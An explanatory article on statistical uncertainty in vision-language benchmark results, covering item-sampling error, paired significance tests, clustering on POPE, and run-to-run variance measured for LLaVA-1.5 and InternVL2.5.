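# How far to trust small reported gains on vision-language benchmarks

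## What is a few-point gain on a vision-language benchmark?

A vision-language model takes images and text as input and answers in text. For example, it might be shown a photograph of a kitchen and asked to answer yes or no to "Is there a chair in the image?", or be asked to read a value off a chart. Researchers compare such models on benchmarks, which are fixed sets of items. Each item is a test question with its image and accepted answer, and a score is usually the percentage of items that a model gets right. Papers on new training methods commonly cite a gain of one to five points over an earlier score, and sometimes much less, as evidence that the method works. *Evaluating Variance in Visual Question Answering Benchmarks* (SR, 2025) notes that the literature often credits design changes with gains of half a point to one point, and that most papers give a single score per benchmark with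 no range around it.

### How the models work

Most open models have three parts. An image encoder turns the picture into a series of vectors (lists of numbers). A small network called the connector converts these vectors into the form in which a language model receives words. The language model, the kind used in text chatbots, then produces the answer. *Improved Baselines with Visual Instruction Tuning* (Liu, Li and colleagues, 2023) introduced LLaVA-1.5, an open model that uses CLIP as the encoder, Vicuna with 7 or 13 billion parameters as the language model, and a two-layer network as the connector.

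*Evaluating Object Hallucination in Large Vision-Language Models* (Li, Du and colleagues, 2023) describes training in three steps. Developers first train the encoder on images and, separately, the language model on text. They then train on pairs of images and captions until the language model can produce a sensible caption from the encoder's output. The last step is visual instruction tuning, in which the model learns from example questions and requests about images, paired with good answers. LLaVA-1.5 used an existing encoder and language model, so Liu and colleagues needed only 558,000 caption pairs, 665,000 instruction examples and about 26 hours on one machine with eight graphics processors. A university group can therefore train its own variant, which is probably one reason so many papers on new methods start from LLaVA-1.5.

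A checkpoint is the set of weights that a developer saves from a training run. To answer a question, the checkpoint repeatedly assigns a probability to every possible next token (a word or piece of a word), and the software picks one. Greedy decoding always picks the most probable token, while sampling draws at random from the probabilities. Some methods for reducing hallucination change only this picking rule and leave the weights unchanged.

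### Three things called alignment

In this literature, "alignment" often means matching image and text representations, so that the language model can use the vectors for a picture of a dog as it uses the word "dog". This is why Liu and colleagues call the caption step "alignment pretraining", and *Visual Instruction Tuning Aligns Modalities through Abstraction* (2026) uses "aligns" in the same sense.

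"Alignment" also covers tuning on human preferences. People compare answers to the same question, and developers adjust the model towards the preferred ones, which here are those that stay true to the picture. *An Introduction to Vision-Language Modeling* (2024) gives LLaVA-RLHF as an example. It mixes the two meanings when it says that LLaVA "may misalign the vision and language modalities", leading to hallucination, and presents preference tuning as the remedy.

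Safety researchers also use "alignment" to mean training a model to refuse harmful requests, including requests that arrive partly inside an image. A test of this has to count how often the model refuses harmful requests and how often it wrongly refuses harmless ones, and none of the benchmarks described below does so. A higher score on an object-recognition quiz may show better use of the image, but it is no evidence of safer behaviour, whatever the paper calls its method. An alignment gain is a higher score that a paper credits to training or decoding meant to make answers better fit the image, human preferences or safety rules, and the reader has to ask which of these the score could reflect.

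### Seven benchmarks

In *On Benchmarking Multimodal Large Language Models*, Stevens compiled the published scores of recent small models and concluded that their developers disagree about which benchmarks are most meaningful. Developers still report POPE, BLINK and MMMU, among others.

*POPE* (Li and colleagues) tests for object hallucination, which is naming or affirming an object that is not in the image. *MMMU* (Yue, Ni and colleagues, 2023) uses questions from college exams and textbooks in 30 subjects. *MM-Vet* (Yu, Yang and colleagues, 2023) has open-ended questions that need several skills at once, such as reading an equation off a blackboard and solving it. *BLINK* (Fu, Hu and colleagues, 2024) turns classic computer-vision tasks into multiple-choice questions, such as which of two marked points is nearer the camera. *V\** (Wu and Xie, 2023) tests for small details in very large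 photographs. *VizWiz Grand Challenge* (2018) contains questions from blind people who photographed something and spoke a question about it, and over a quarter of the questions can't be answered from the picture. *GQA* (Hudson and Manning, 2019) uses questions generated by a program from structured descriptions of the objects in a scene and their relations.

The last column of the table shows how many more questions a model must answer correctly to gain one point of accuracy.

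| Benchmark | Task | Items | Scoring | Items per point |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| POPE, Li and colleagues | Is a named object in the image? | 3,000 in each of three splits | Yes or no; F1 or accuracy | 30 |
| MMMU, Yue and colleagues | College-level questions | 900 validation, 10,500 test | Accuracy; 94% multiple choice | 9 or 105 |
| MM-Vet, Yu and colleagues | Open questions combining skills | 218 | GPT-4 grades each answer from 0 to 1 | 2.2 |
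| BLINK, Fu and colleagues | 14 tasks of visual perception | 3,807, half validation and half test | Multiple-choice accuracy | 19 in either half |
| V\*Bench, Wu and Xie | Details in large photographs | 191 (115 attribute, 76 spatial) | Multiple-choice accuracy | 1.9 |
| VizWiz, *VizWiz Grand Challenge* | Blind people's questions about their photographs | 8,000 test | Agreement with ten people's answers | 80 |
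| GQA, Hudson and Manning | Objects and their relations | 12,578 as run by SR | Short-answer accuracy | 126 |

One point on GQA represents more than a hundred questions, compared with about two on MM-Vet or V\*Bench. On V\*Bench's 76 spatial items, a single question changes the score by 1.3 points.

### How POPE works

Li and colleagues built POPE because the older measure of hallucination, which counts the false objects in a model's captions, gave very different results when they reworded the request for a caption. POPE asks the model yes-or-no questions instead. The team drew 500 random images with more than three marked objects each from the validation set of COCO, a collection of photographs in which annotators marked 80 kinds of object. For each image they wrote six questions of the form "Is there a chair in the image?", three about objects that are present and three about objects that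 are absent. This gives 3,000 questions, half with the answer yes.

They did this three times, and the three splits differ only in how they choose the absent objects. The random split draws them at random. The popular split uses the three absent objects that are most common in the whole collection. The adversarial split uses the three absent objects that most often appear alongside the objects present, so a picture of a desk with a laptop and a mouse might prompt a question about a missing keyboard. Neuhaus and Hein (2025) note in *RePOPE* that the images and the yes-questions are identical in all three splits. An average over the splits therefore covers 9,000 answers but at most 6,000 different questions about 500 images, with each yes-question counted three times.

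The main metric is F1, which combines two shares. Precision is the share of the model's yes-answers that are correct, recall is the share of present objects that the model affirms, and F1 is their harmonic mean:

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

A model that answers yes to every question gets an F1 of 66.7, because its precision is 50% and its recall is 100%. One early model, MultiModal-GPT, did exactly this on the popular and adversarial splits. A model can therefore score an F1 in the high sixties without using the image. The splits do separate models that use the image. The F1 of InstructBLIP, the best of the five models in the original study, fell from 89.3 on the random split to 78.5 on the adversarial one. Its recall hardly changed, but its precision dropped from 85% to 68%, so nearly all the loss came from saying yes to plausible objects that were not in the image.

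Papers run POPE in different ways, so two gains of the same size may rest on quite different evidence. *Mitigating Object Hallucination via Concentric Causal Attention* (2024) uses a version with 27,000 questions over three image collections. *Logit Lens Supervision for Patch-Level Explanations in Vision-Language Models* (2026) reports results only on the popular split, after fine-tuning on about 160,000 questions of the same format. *Detecting Object Hallucinations in Large Vision-Language Models via Cross-Modal Attention Drifts* (2026) uses 1,500 images.

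### What a results table claims

A typical results table has a row for each model, a column for each benchmark, and the best figure in each column in bold. The bold shows only which model ranks first, so a lead of 0.1 looks the same as a lead of 10. The abstract then often describes the top-ranked model as the best. *MM-Vet v2* (2024), a longer successor to MM-Vet, calls Claude 3.5 Sonnet "the best model" with 71.8 points, against 71.0 for GPT-4o, though it adds that the lead is slight.

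Papers usually also include an ablation table, which shows how scores change as ingredients of a method are added or removed one at a time. In the table for LLaVA-1.5, the MM-Vet score went from 30.8 to 30.3 when Liu and colleagues raised the image resolution, to 30.7 when they added the GQA training data, and to 31.1 when they added a set of text conversations. Each of these changes equals about one question out of 218. Replacing the 7-billion-parameter language model with the 13-billion one brought the score to 36.1, a gain of eleven questions, and this is the step they single out in their discussion of MM-Vet. The MM-Vet scores alone are not enough to distinguish the smaller steps from no effect, though those steps have some support from another benchmark, MME, where the score rose each time.

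Authors do not always judge gains and losses by the same standard. When Wu and Xie added a visual search module to their model, its POPE score rose from 76.5 to 82.4 and its MM-Vet score fell from 30.4 to 27.7. They interpreted the rise as reduced hallucination, but attributed the fall partly to MM-Vet's small size and its reliance on GPT-4 as grader. Their caution about MM-Vet is sound, and POPE is a much larger test. But the same caution would apply if the MM-Vet score had risen by 2.7 points, and authors seldom apply it to gains.

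### Chance, with a coin

Suppose a coin lands heads in 60 of 100 tosses, and we want to know whether it is biased. The standard error is the typical distance between an estimate and the value that unlimited data would give. For 100 tosses it is about 5 percentage points, and halving it takes four times as many tosses. A 95% confidence interval is a range calculated so that, if the whole experiment were repeated many times, 95% of such ranges would contain the true value. Here it runs from roughly 50% to 70% heads, so a fair coin is just about compatible with the result.

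The p-value is the probability that a fair coin would land at least this far from an even split, in either direction. For 60 heads it is just under 6%. It is not the probability that the coin is fair, which also depends on how common biased coins are. By convention, researchers call a result statistically significant when the p-value is below 5%, so 60 heads is just short of significant and 61 would be enough.

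Power is the probability that a test detects a real bias. If a coin lands heads 60% of the time, 100 tosses will give a significant result a little less than half the time. If it lands heads 52% of the time, 100 tosses will give one in about one experiment in twenty, hardly more often than with a fair coin. Similarly, a test on a short benchmark can easily miss a real improvement of two points, so a gain that falls short of significance does not show that the method is useless.

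Benchmark items are like the coin tosses. The makers of a test could have written other, equally suitable questions, so a model's score on the test is an estimate of how it would do on all suitable questions. Comparing two models on the same items takes a little more care than judging one coin.

### Three claims that one gain may support

The most modest claim is that this checkpoint scores higher on these items. If both scores are correct and come from the same procedure, the claim is true and needs no statistics to support it. It matters little to anyone who does not plan to use the model on those exact items.

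Readers usually want to know whether this checkpoint is better on new images and questions of the same kind. Answering that requires generalizing from the data, and how far one can generalize depends on the benchmark. *Logit Lens Supervision for Patch-Level Explanations in Vision-Language Models* generalizes broadly, taking higher POPE accuracy to mean fewer hallucinations and "consequently, better performance on VQA tasks", that is, on answering questions about images in general. Li and colleagues, who created POPE, warn against this inference. In their tests, MiniGPT-4 beat LLaVA on POPE questions about one image collection, 72.5 to 66.6, but lost to it on general questions about the same collection, 38.7 to 50.5. A comparison of two early models cannot rule out that the two scores usually rise together, but it does support Li and colleagues' call to measure both.

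A methods paper needs an even stronger claim, that its method produces better models. *Mitigating Object Hallucination via Concentric Causal Attention* reports accuracy 5.5 to 7.9 points above its baseline on POPE, and concludes that reorganising the visual tokens is important for vision-language alignment. That conclusion is about what would happen if someone else trained a model this way, perhaps from another starting point. A single checkpoint is only one sample of the models the method could have produced, just as the test questions are a sample of those the benchmark's makers could have asked. Testing that checkpoint on more questions gives a more precise estimate of its accuracy but doesn't reduce the uncertainty due to variation between training runs.

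Several other things can produce a gain of a few points:

- The test questions may happen to suit the new model, and another equally suitable set might have favoured the old one.
- The same method, trained or evaluated again, might give a lower score.
- The prompt, the grader or mistakes in the answer key, which Neuhaus and Hein documented for POPE, may favour one of the two models.
- The authors may have tried many versions and reported the highest score, which tends to overstate the true value.
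- Test images, questions or answers may have been in the training data.
- The model may have become better at guessing answers from the question alone, without using the image.

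## How large must a gain be before the choice of test questions cannot explain it?

Item-sampling error is the uncertainty in a score that comes from testing on one set of questions rather than another equally suitable set. The smallest gain that this error cannot plausibly explain depends on the number of questions and on how often the two models disagree. A gain of about one point is usually enough on one POPE split of 3,000 questions, but seven or eight points may not be enough on a set of 100.

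### The error in one score

Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, treats the questions in a test as a random draw from an imaginary, unlimited stock of similar questions. The model's true accuracy is its accuracy on the whole stock. If every answer is simply right (1) or wrong (0), the variance of a single answer is p(1 − p), where p is the accuracy. Averaging over N independent questions divides the variance by N, and the standard error is the square root of the result:

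SE = √(p(1 − p) / N)

For a model with 87% accuracy on 3,000 POPE questions, the formula gives a standard error of 0.6 points and a 95% confidence interval of roughly 86% to 88%. The standard error is 1.7 points for a model with 50% on MMMU's 900 validation questions, and 3.1 points for one with 75% on the 191 items of V\*Bench. The formula overstates the standard error when a grader awards partial marks, as on MM-Vet, and Miller recommends computing the variance from the item scores instead.

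Greedy decoding does not remove the error that comes from the choice of test questions. Wang (2025), in *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*, gives the example of two models that get 50 and 52 of 100 true-or-false questions right. Even if each model repeats its own answers on every run, a different 100 questions could easily reverse their order.

Hardly anyone builds a benchmark by drawing questions at random. POPE comes fairly close, since Li and colleagues picked its images at random from a larger collection, but the questions in MMMU come from exams and textbooks that its makers chose. For a benchmark like MMMU, the standard error describes how much results would vary if the same people built another set of questions in the same way. It does not cover a move to a different kind of image, such as the photographs in VizWiz, so it is best read as a minimum for the uncertainty. Wang allows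 that the standard error is irrelevant in one case, when only the particular questions in the test matter, as in a driving-theory test with a published list of questions.

### The error in a difference

Two models are normally tested on the same questions. An easy or hard set shifts both scores in the same direction, so much of the luck cancels when one score is subtracted from the other. If the models had answered different questions, the standard error of the gap between them would be √(SE_A² + SE_B²), about 1.4 times that of one score. For two models near 87% on a POPE split, it would be 0.87 points, so a gain would have to reach 1.7 points to be significant. A paired comparison can usually detect smaller gains because it accounts for the shared questions.

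For each item, write +1 if only the new model is right, −1 if only the old model is right, and 0 if both are right or both are wrong. The average of these numbers is the gain, g. Their squares are 1 wherever exactly one model is right and 0 everywhere else, so the average square is the disagreement rate, d. A variance is the average square minus the square of the average, which here is d − g². Hence

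SE of the gain = √((d − g²) / N)

Wang derives the same expression. For small gains g² hardly matters, and the precision depends almost entirely on d and N.

Suppose two models disagree on 180 of 3,000 POPE questions (6%). The standard error of the gain is then 0.45 points. The gain divided by its standard error is z, and a z above 1.96 means a p-value below 5%. A gain of 0.5 points has a z of 1.1, and two equally good models would show a gap at least that large about a quarter of the time. They would show a gap of at least 1.5 points, where z is 3.4, less than once in a thousand tests.

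If two models disagree on 15% of the items in a 100-item set, a 3-point gain means that the new model alone was right on nine items and the old model alone on six. The standard error is 3.9 points, so z is 0.8. This is far weaker evidence than the 1.5-point gain on POPE, even though the gain is twice as large.

### McNemar's test and the paired bootstrap

McNemar's test treats the disagreements as coin tosses. Let b be the number of items that only the new model gets right, and c the number that only the old model gets right. If the models are equally good, each disagreement is equally likely to favor either one, so b should behave like the number of heads in b + c tosses of a fair coin. With many disagreements, z = (b − c) / √(b + c) is accurate enough. With few, one adds up the exact coin-toss probabilities. In the 100-item example, a fair coin would give a split at least as uneven as 9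 to 6 about 61% of the time. For a significant result, the 15 disagreements would have to split at least 12 to 3, a gain of nine points.

The paired bootstrap estimates the same uncertainty by simulation. A computer draws N items at random from the benchmark, putting each one back after drawing it, so some items appear more than once and others not at all. It then calculates the gain on this new set, keeping the two models' answers to each item together. After several thousand rounds, the middle 95% of the simulated gains form a confidence interval. Wang shows that for right-or-wrong items, the bootstrap and the sign test (an older name for McNemar's test) give nearly the same answer. Miller considers the bootstrap unnecessary for plain averages and reserves it for more complicated measures or sampling schemes. The formula with d and g works for POPE accuracy, but POPE's F1 needs the bootstrap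 because it isn't an average over items.

*Toward Cognitive Supersensing in Multimodal Large Language Model* (2026) applies both methods to a gain of 2.3 points over its strongest baseline with the same base model. The bootstrap interval runs from 0.7 to 3.9 points, and the exact McNemar test gives p = 0.0265. Both results are evidence that the choice of questions doesn't explain the gain, but they don't fit together well, because an interval of that width would normally go with a p-value of about 0.005. The bootstrap kept the share of each question category fixed, which may have narrowed the interval. The values of b and c would resolve the discrepancy. The paper also treats the tests as validating its training pipeline, which goes too far because both tests compare only two fixed checkpoints.

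Much smaller gains can be statistically significant if the comparison is precise enough. *VisConf* (2026) tests a method for choosing among several answers from the same model. On 4,230 questions, its average lead over the closest rival method was 0.49 points, with an interval from 0.32 to 0.66. Both methods choose from the same pool of answers, so they probably rarely disagree. The figure also averages over nine combinations of model and benchmark and, for the smaller pools, over 100 random subsets of answers to each question. In an ordinary results table, with one answer per question, a half-point gain on 4,230 questions would be significant only if the two models disagreed on fewer than about 3% of them.

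### Overlapping intervals do not show a tie

Papers that report uncertainty often give a confidence interval for each model, but two models can differ significantly even when their intervals overlap. Take again two models near 87% on a POPE split. Their intervals overlap until the scores are 2.4 points apart, but a gain of 1.7 points would be significant even if the models had answered different questions. With the same questions and 6% disagreement, 0.9 points is enough, so any gain between 0.9 and 2.4 points would be significant despite the overlap.

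Inferring a difference from intervals that do not overlap is safer, because the standard error of a difference can never exceed the sum of the two separate standard errors. If the 95% intervals do not overlap and the items are independent, the difference is significant. Dai, Wang and Xie (2026), however, warn in *All the Facts, Still the Wrong Answer* that neither overlap nor its absence is a significance test, and that models tested on shared items require a paired analysis.

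*Seeing Is Not Enough* (Dai, Huang and colleagues, 2026) tested how well five models could name the stage of an activity in a photograph, using two prompts. On one family of images, the models were right 53.4% of the time with the simpler prompt (interval 49.1 to 57.6) and 46.4% with the more elaborate one (42.2 to 50.7). The intervals overlap. But only the simpler prompt gave the right answer in 159 cases, and only the elaborate one did in 122, and McNemar's test on those counts gives p = 0.032.

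That p-value is probably too low. The 530 pairs of answers come from only 106 images, each shown to five models. If an image that favours one prompt for one model tends to favour it for the others, the pairs provide fewer than 530 independent pieces of evidence. A correlation of just 0.1 between the models' differences between prompts on the same image would raise the p-value to about 0.06.

### How many items a given gain needs

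To plan a test, one chooses the smallest gain worth detecting and asks how many items would reveal it with 80% power. The observed gain must exceed 1.96 standard errors to be significant. For 80% of results to clear that bar, the true gain has to lie another 0.84 standard errors above it. Setting g equal to 2.8 standard errors and solving for N gives

N = 7.85 × (d − g²) / g²

With 10% disagreement between two models, detecting a gain of 1 point takes about 7,800 questions, 2 points about 2,000, and 5 points about 310. Halving the gain roughly quadruples the number of questions needed. Miller calculates that detecting a 3-point gain takes 969 questions, assuming a variance equivalent to about 11% disagreement, and suggests that new tests should contain at least 1,000.

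An ordinary sample-size calculator that uses only the two accuracies gives the wrong answer here because it assumes that the models answer different questions. For accuracies of 87% and 88%, it gives about 17,000 items per model. *The Cost of Language* (2026) points out that such calculations do not apply to paired predictions, where power depends on the items on which the two models disagree.

The table applies the formulas to the benchmarks introduced earlier, assuming 10% disagreement, independent items and right-or-wrong marking. The rows for MM-Vet and VizWiz are only approximate because those benchmarks give partial marks.

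| Benchmark | Items | Smallest significant gain (points) | True gain detected with 80% power (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| V\*Bench | 191 | 4.5 | 6.3 |
| MM-Vet | 218 | 4.2 | 5.9 |
| MMMU, validation | 900 | 2.1 | 2.9 |
| BLINK, one half | about 1,900 | 1.4 | 2.0 |
| POPE, one split | 3,000 | 1.1 | 1.6 |
| VizWiz, test | 8,000 | 0.7 | 1.0 |
| MMMU, test | 10,500 | 0.6 | 0.9 |
| GQA | 12,578 | 0.6 | 0.8 |

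Two variants of one model may well disagree on less than 10% of items, and two unrelated models on much more. The figures grow with the square root of d, the share of items on which the two models disagree. Compared with their values at 10% disagreement, they are 1.4 times as large at 20% and half as large at 2.5%.

Researchers sometimes knowingly use a short test. *Do Medical Vision Language Models Actually See?* (2026) compares four models on only 100 items from each of four medical benchmarks, to keep it practical to run every model under six conditions. It uses a paired bootstrap and counts a difference as significant only if the interval excludes zero. This is careful practice, but pairing can't fully make up for the small number of items. If two of the models disagreed on 15% of the 400 items, a gain would still need to reach almost four points to be significant.

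### When a paper gives only two scores

Most papers publish averages rather than answers to individual items, so the reader cannot calculate d. Wang offers a rule of thumb that the variance of the difference between two models is close to the variance of one model alone, which makes the standard error of the gain about √(p(1 − p) / N). Using this rule amounts to assuming that d is p(1 − p), which is 11% for models near 87% and 25% for models near 50%. Two models with independent errors would disagree twice as often.

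The rule works because questions differ greatly in difficulty. If two models have the same chance u of answering a question correctly and answer independently, they will disagree on it with probability 2u(1 − u), which is small when the question is very easy or very hard. Wang found that a U-shaped curve, the beta distribution with parameters p and 1 − p, describes the spread of u across questions well. Averaging 2u(1 − u) over that distribution gives exactly p(1 − p).

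The rule can be used to check gains in published tables. A larger language model raised LLaVA-1.5's MM-Vet score by five points. The standard error is about 3.1 points, so the gain is 1.6 standard errors, short of significance, though partial marks make the true error somewhat smaller. Wu and Xie's visual search module lowered their MM-Vet score by 2.7 points, or 0.9 standard errors, which the choice of questions could easily explain. The module also raised their POPE score by 5.9 points. If one treats that score as accuracy on 3,000 questions, the rise is more than seven standard errors, too large for the choice of questions to explain.

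Wang measured all this on language models, using more than 100,000 pairs of them and text tests such as coding and mathematics, so applying it to vision-language models is an assumption. Wang also found an exception on tests where guesses are often right, such as the multiple-choice test MMLU. There, models near chance level disagree almost as often as independent guessers. Many BLINK scores are not far above chance, so the rule probably understates the error there. *Seeing Is Not Enough* also found more disagreement than the rule would predict. On the images described above, the two prompts led to different results in 281 of 530 cases, or 53%, compared with a predicted 25%. However, that comparison was between prompts rather than models, and the team counted unreadable answers as wrong.

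The rule can also be too strict. If a decoding method leaves most of a model's answers unchanged, there will be few disagreements, and even a small gain may be significant. The rule is still good enough for a first sorting. A z above 3 would remain significant even if the true disagreement rate were twice the assumed one, and a z below 1 is weak evidence unless the models agree on nearly everything. For values in between, a reader needs the models' answers to each question to judge whether the gain is significant.

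### Several questions about one image

The formulas so far assume that questions are independent. But a blurred photograph can affect the answers to every question about it, so six questions about one image may carry less information than six questions about six images. Questions that share an image form a cluster. To compute a clustered standard error, Miller multiplies the deviations from the average score for every pair of questions in the same cluster and adds these products to the ordinary variance. The products cancel out if the answers within a cluster are unrelated, but if the answers always rise and fall together, the whole cluster counts as one question.

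The correction for clustering can be large. DROP, a reading test, has 9,622 questions about only 588 passages. Miller found that the correction raised one model's standard error on DROP from 0.44 to 1.34 points. On MGSM, which repeats 250 mathematics questions in several languages, the standard error almost doubled. On RACE-H, another reading test, it grew by only a tenth.

POPE has six questions per image. If results within clusters of m questions have a correlation of ρ, the variance grows by a factor of 1 + (m − 1)ρ. With ρ = 0.2, the variance on POPE doubles, and the z of the 1.5-point gain in the earlier example falls from 3.4 to 2.4. In the worst case, with ρ = 1, the standard error is 2.4 times as large. *Mitigating Object Hallucination via Concentric Causal Attention* reports POPE gains of at least 5.5 points. At an accuracy of about 80% on 3,000 questions, a 5.5-point gain has a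 z of 7.5 by Wang's rule and 3.1 in the worst case, so the choice of questions is very unlikely to explain a gain of this size on POPE.

Averaging over POPE's three splits counts each of the 1,500 shared yes-questions three times. If the models disagree equally often about present and absent objects, the average is only as precise as 4,500 separate questions would be, even before allowing for shared images. Using all 9,000 answers as N then makes the standard error too small by a factor of 1.4. If a method changes only the answers about present objects, the factor is 1.7. Under greedy decoding, half of the answers behind each split's figure are identical across splits, so a gain on all three is not three independent confirmations.

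Clustering can increase or reduce the error, so one has to calculate its effect from the data. In *Reading ≠ Seeing*, Zhou, Yu and colleagues (2026) asked about the font family, size, style and colour of the text in each of 250 images, and calculated intervals as if the 1,000 questions were independent. GPT-5.2 named the colour correctly 99.6% of the time but the style only 31.2%. Since every image has one question the model almost always gets right and one it usually gets wrong, deviations from the average score partly cancel within each image, and the correct interval could be narrower than the published one.

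The simplest remedy is to resample images instead of questions. *Not All Error Yields to Scale* (2026) does this to compare two formulas for how errors change with scale, using 3,175 distinct questions about 2,253 images. Each time the bootstrap draws an image, it includes all the questions about that image and all the models' answers to them. The comparison still favored the same formula. For POPE, one would draw from the 500 images and keep each image's answers from all three splits together.

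Miller uses two imaginary models, Galleon and Dreadnought, to show how much a test's size and the clustering of its questions can change the reading of a results table. Galleon leads by 2.5 points on a test of 5,000 questions. Dreadnought leads by 3.1 points on a test of 164 questions and by 2.7 points on MGSM. Only Galleon's lead is statistically significant, even though Dreadnought wins two of the three tests by slightly wider margins.

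### Very small sets

The formulas with z rely on the normal distribution, the bell curve that averages of many independent results roughly follow. The approximation fails when there are very few results or when scores are close to 0% or 100%. Dai, Wang and Xie report a model that solved 400 of 400 simple tasks. The ordinary formula gives a standard error of zero, as if the true accuracy were certainly 100%. They instead use the Wilson interval, which includes every true accuracy reasonably compatible with the result. Here it runs from 99.05% to 100%. For another model, which succeeded in one of eight attempts, the Wilson interval runs from 2% to 47%, while the ordinary formula would put the lower end at about −10%.

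In a paired comparison, the normal approximation needs a large number of disagreements between the models. Wang regards it as adequate above roughly 100 items, but a test set of any size may contain only a handful of disagreements. Suppose two models disagree on eight of the 76 spatial items in V\*Bench, and the new model is right on seven of the eight. The gain is 7.9 points. The normal approximation gives p = 0.03, while the exact McNemar test gives p = 0.07.

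The exact test also provides a check that does not require d. Five wins and no losses give p = 0.063, and six wins and no losses give p = 0.031. With right-or-wrong marking, a net gain of fewer than six items therefore cannot be significant at the 0.05 level, even if the two models agree on every other item. Six items are 0.2 points on a POPE split, 3.1 points on V\*Bench and 7.9 points on its spatial part.

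### A benchmark redrawn a thousand times

Researchers can observe item-sampling error directly by drawing many test sets from a large pool of questions. Feng, Lian and colleagues (2025) did this in *Visually Prompted Benchmarks Are Surprisingly Fragile* for two BLINK tasks, judging which of two points is nearer the camera and matching a marked point in one image to its counterpart in another. BLINK has only 100 to 200 items per task in each split, according to the team's blog post, *Visually Prompted Tasks are Fragile*, so they built VPBench, a pool about ten times as large, from existing datasets. They drew 1,000 random sets of 100 items from it for each task and ranked nine models on every set. The ranking changed considerably from set to set, although only the choice of items differed.

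Sampling theory predicts that the scores and the ranking will vary across such sets, although Feng and colleagues write that they "should remain constant". At 75% accuracy, 100 items give a standard error of 4.3 points for one model and, under Wang's rule, about the same for the difference between two. A model with a true lead of three points would then come out behind in roughly one set in four. Nine models form 36 pairs, so some of them will almost always change places. In one BLINK leaderboard that the team prints, every score is a multiple of 1/85, which implies a test of 85 items. Second and sixth place on it are two correct answers apart.

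The scores also varied more from set to set than on MME, a benchmark that relies more on knowledge. Feng and colleagues attribute this to lower accuracy, typically 30% to 60% on tasks like BLINK's compared with 80% to 90% on more mature tests. This is consistent with the standard error on 100 items, which is 5 points at 50% accuracy and 3 points at 90%. Any test of 100 hard questions would therefore show some of the fragility their title refers to, whether or not its images contain markers. They also found that the colour and size of the markers change the ranking, a separate problem that more questions would not fix.

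They advise treating models as effectively tied when their intervals overlap substantially. This is sensible for a public leaderboard of unrelated models, where readers see only averages. But when a new method is compared with its own baseline on the same items, this advice ignores the information gained by pairing their results item by item. Readers could then miss a real improvement of one or two points on a benchmark large enough to detect it.

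## How much does a score move when the same method is run again?

Training the same vision-language model twice with identical data and settings usually produces scores that differ by a few tenths of a point on a benchmark with thousands of questions, and by one to five points on a short one. A paired test between two fixed checkpoints does not capture this variation. A gain shows that a method produces better models only if it also exceeds the run variance, which is how much a score changes when the same method is trained or evaluated again on the same items.

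### Where the variation comes from

Any part of a network without pretrained weights starts from random numbers. In LLaVA-1.5, only the connector starts this way. The training software also shuffles the examples, and because the model updates its weights after every small batch, a different order leads to different weights. A seed, the number that fixes a program's sequence of random draws, normally controls both the initial weights and the data order.

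Some variation remains even with a fixed seed. A graphics processor adds numbers in parallel, in an order that can vary, and rounds after each addition, so the same sum can differ in its last digits. Training amplifies these differences. Jordan (2023), in *On the Variance of Neural Network Training with respect to Test Sets*, repeated an earlier experiment in which changing one bit of the starting weights made two networks' predictions differ as much as using two different seeds would. The result held, though it depended on how long training lasted. Researchers disagree about which source of variation matters most. Of the studies Jordan reviews, one found that fixing the initial weights made repeated runs more alike but fixing the data order did not, while another found that data order had the larger effect.

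The last source of variation is the random sampling of answers, which can change a score even when the checkpoint stays the same. Greedy decoding removes this randomness, but rounding differences can still change which token the model picks when two have nearly equal probabilities.

### Repeated training of LLaVA-1.5 and InternVL2.5

SR measured how much scores vary between runs on 14 vision-language benchmarks. It trained LLaVA-1.5 in full five times, changing only the seed. For InternVL2.5, a newer family of open models, it repeated only the final fine-tuning, because the data for the earlier stage is not public. SR also repeated the training five times with a single seed, which left only the variation that the seed does not control.

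The standard deviation, σ, is the typical distance between one run's score and the average over many runs. If two methods have the same σ and a paper runs each once, the difference between their scores has a standard deviation of √2 × σ. The difference must exceed 1.96 times that value, or 2.77σ, before variation between runs is unlikely to explain it. The table multiplies each five-seed standard deviation by 2.77. All figures are in points, and the POPE scores are F1.

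| Test set | LLaVA-1.5-7B: σ, five seeds | Difference needed | σ, one seed | InternVL2.5-8B: σ, five seeds | Difference needed | σ, one seed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| VQAv2 | 0.04 | 0.1 | 0.14 | 0.07 | 0.2 | 0.05 |
| GQA | 0.20 | 0.6 | 0.07 | – | – | – |
| MMMU | 0.22 | 0.6 | 0.34 | – | – | – |
| POPE, popular | 0.20 | 0.6 | 0.29 | 0.21 | 0.6 | 0.55 |
| POPE, random | 0.27 | 0.7 | 0.34 | 0.15 | 0.4 | 0.62 |
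| POPE, adversarial | 0.37 | 1.0 | 0.29 | 0.15 | 0.4 | 0.48 |
| TextVQA | 0.25 | 0.7 | 0.12 | 0.74 | 2.1 | 0.74 |
| ScienceQA | 0.28 | 0.8 | 0.62 | 0.61 | 1.7 | 1.25 |
| SEED-Bench | 0.32 | 0.9 | 0.15 | 0.30 | 0.8 | 0.26 |
| DocVQA | 0.49 | 1.4 | 0.16 | 0.33 | 0.9 | 0.46 |
| ChartQA | – | – | – | 0.47 | 1.3 | 0.83 |
| AI2D | – | – | – | 0.63 | 1.7 | 0.53 |
| MM-Vet | 1.08 | 3.0 | 0.58 | 3.09 | 8.6 | 1.06 |
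| InfographicVQA | 1.14 | 3.2 | 0.20 | 0.43 | 1.2 | 0.22 |
| VizWiz | 1.38 | 3.8 | 0.81 | 0.83 | 2.3 | 0.75 |
| V\*, attribute | 2.25 | 6.2 | 0.70 | – | – | – |
| V\*, spatial | 4.22 | 11.7 | 0.75 | – | – | – |

On the larger benchmarks, a one-point gain from single runs is usually near or above the threshold. On MM-Vet, a three-point gain barely reaches it for LLaVA-1.5 and falls far short for InternVL2.5-8B. The spatial items of V\* offer two choices each, and LLaVA-1.5 gets 54.5% of them right, little better than guessing. Pure guessing on the 76 items would have a standard deviation of 5.7 points, so LLaVA-1.5's deviation of 4.22 is about what one would expect from a model that mostly guesses.

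Fixing the seed didn't consistently reduce the deviation between runs. The deviation fell on 10 of LLaVA-1.5's 15 test sets, but for InternVL2.5-8B it rose on six, fell on six and stayed the same on one. Training both methods with the same seed therefore can't be relied on to cancel run variance, whereas testing them on the same items does cancel some of the item-sampling error.

### How reliable are these deviations?

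Five runs give only a rough estimate of σ. If the scores are normally distributed, the 95% confidence interval for σ runs from 0.6 to 2.9 times the estimate. The 0.6-point threshold for GQA could therefore be anywhere from 0.3 to 1.6 points, and the 3.0-point threshold for LLaVA-1.5 on MM-Vet could be anywhere from 1.8 to 8.6.

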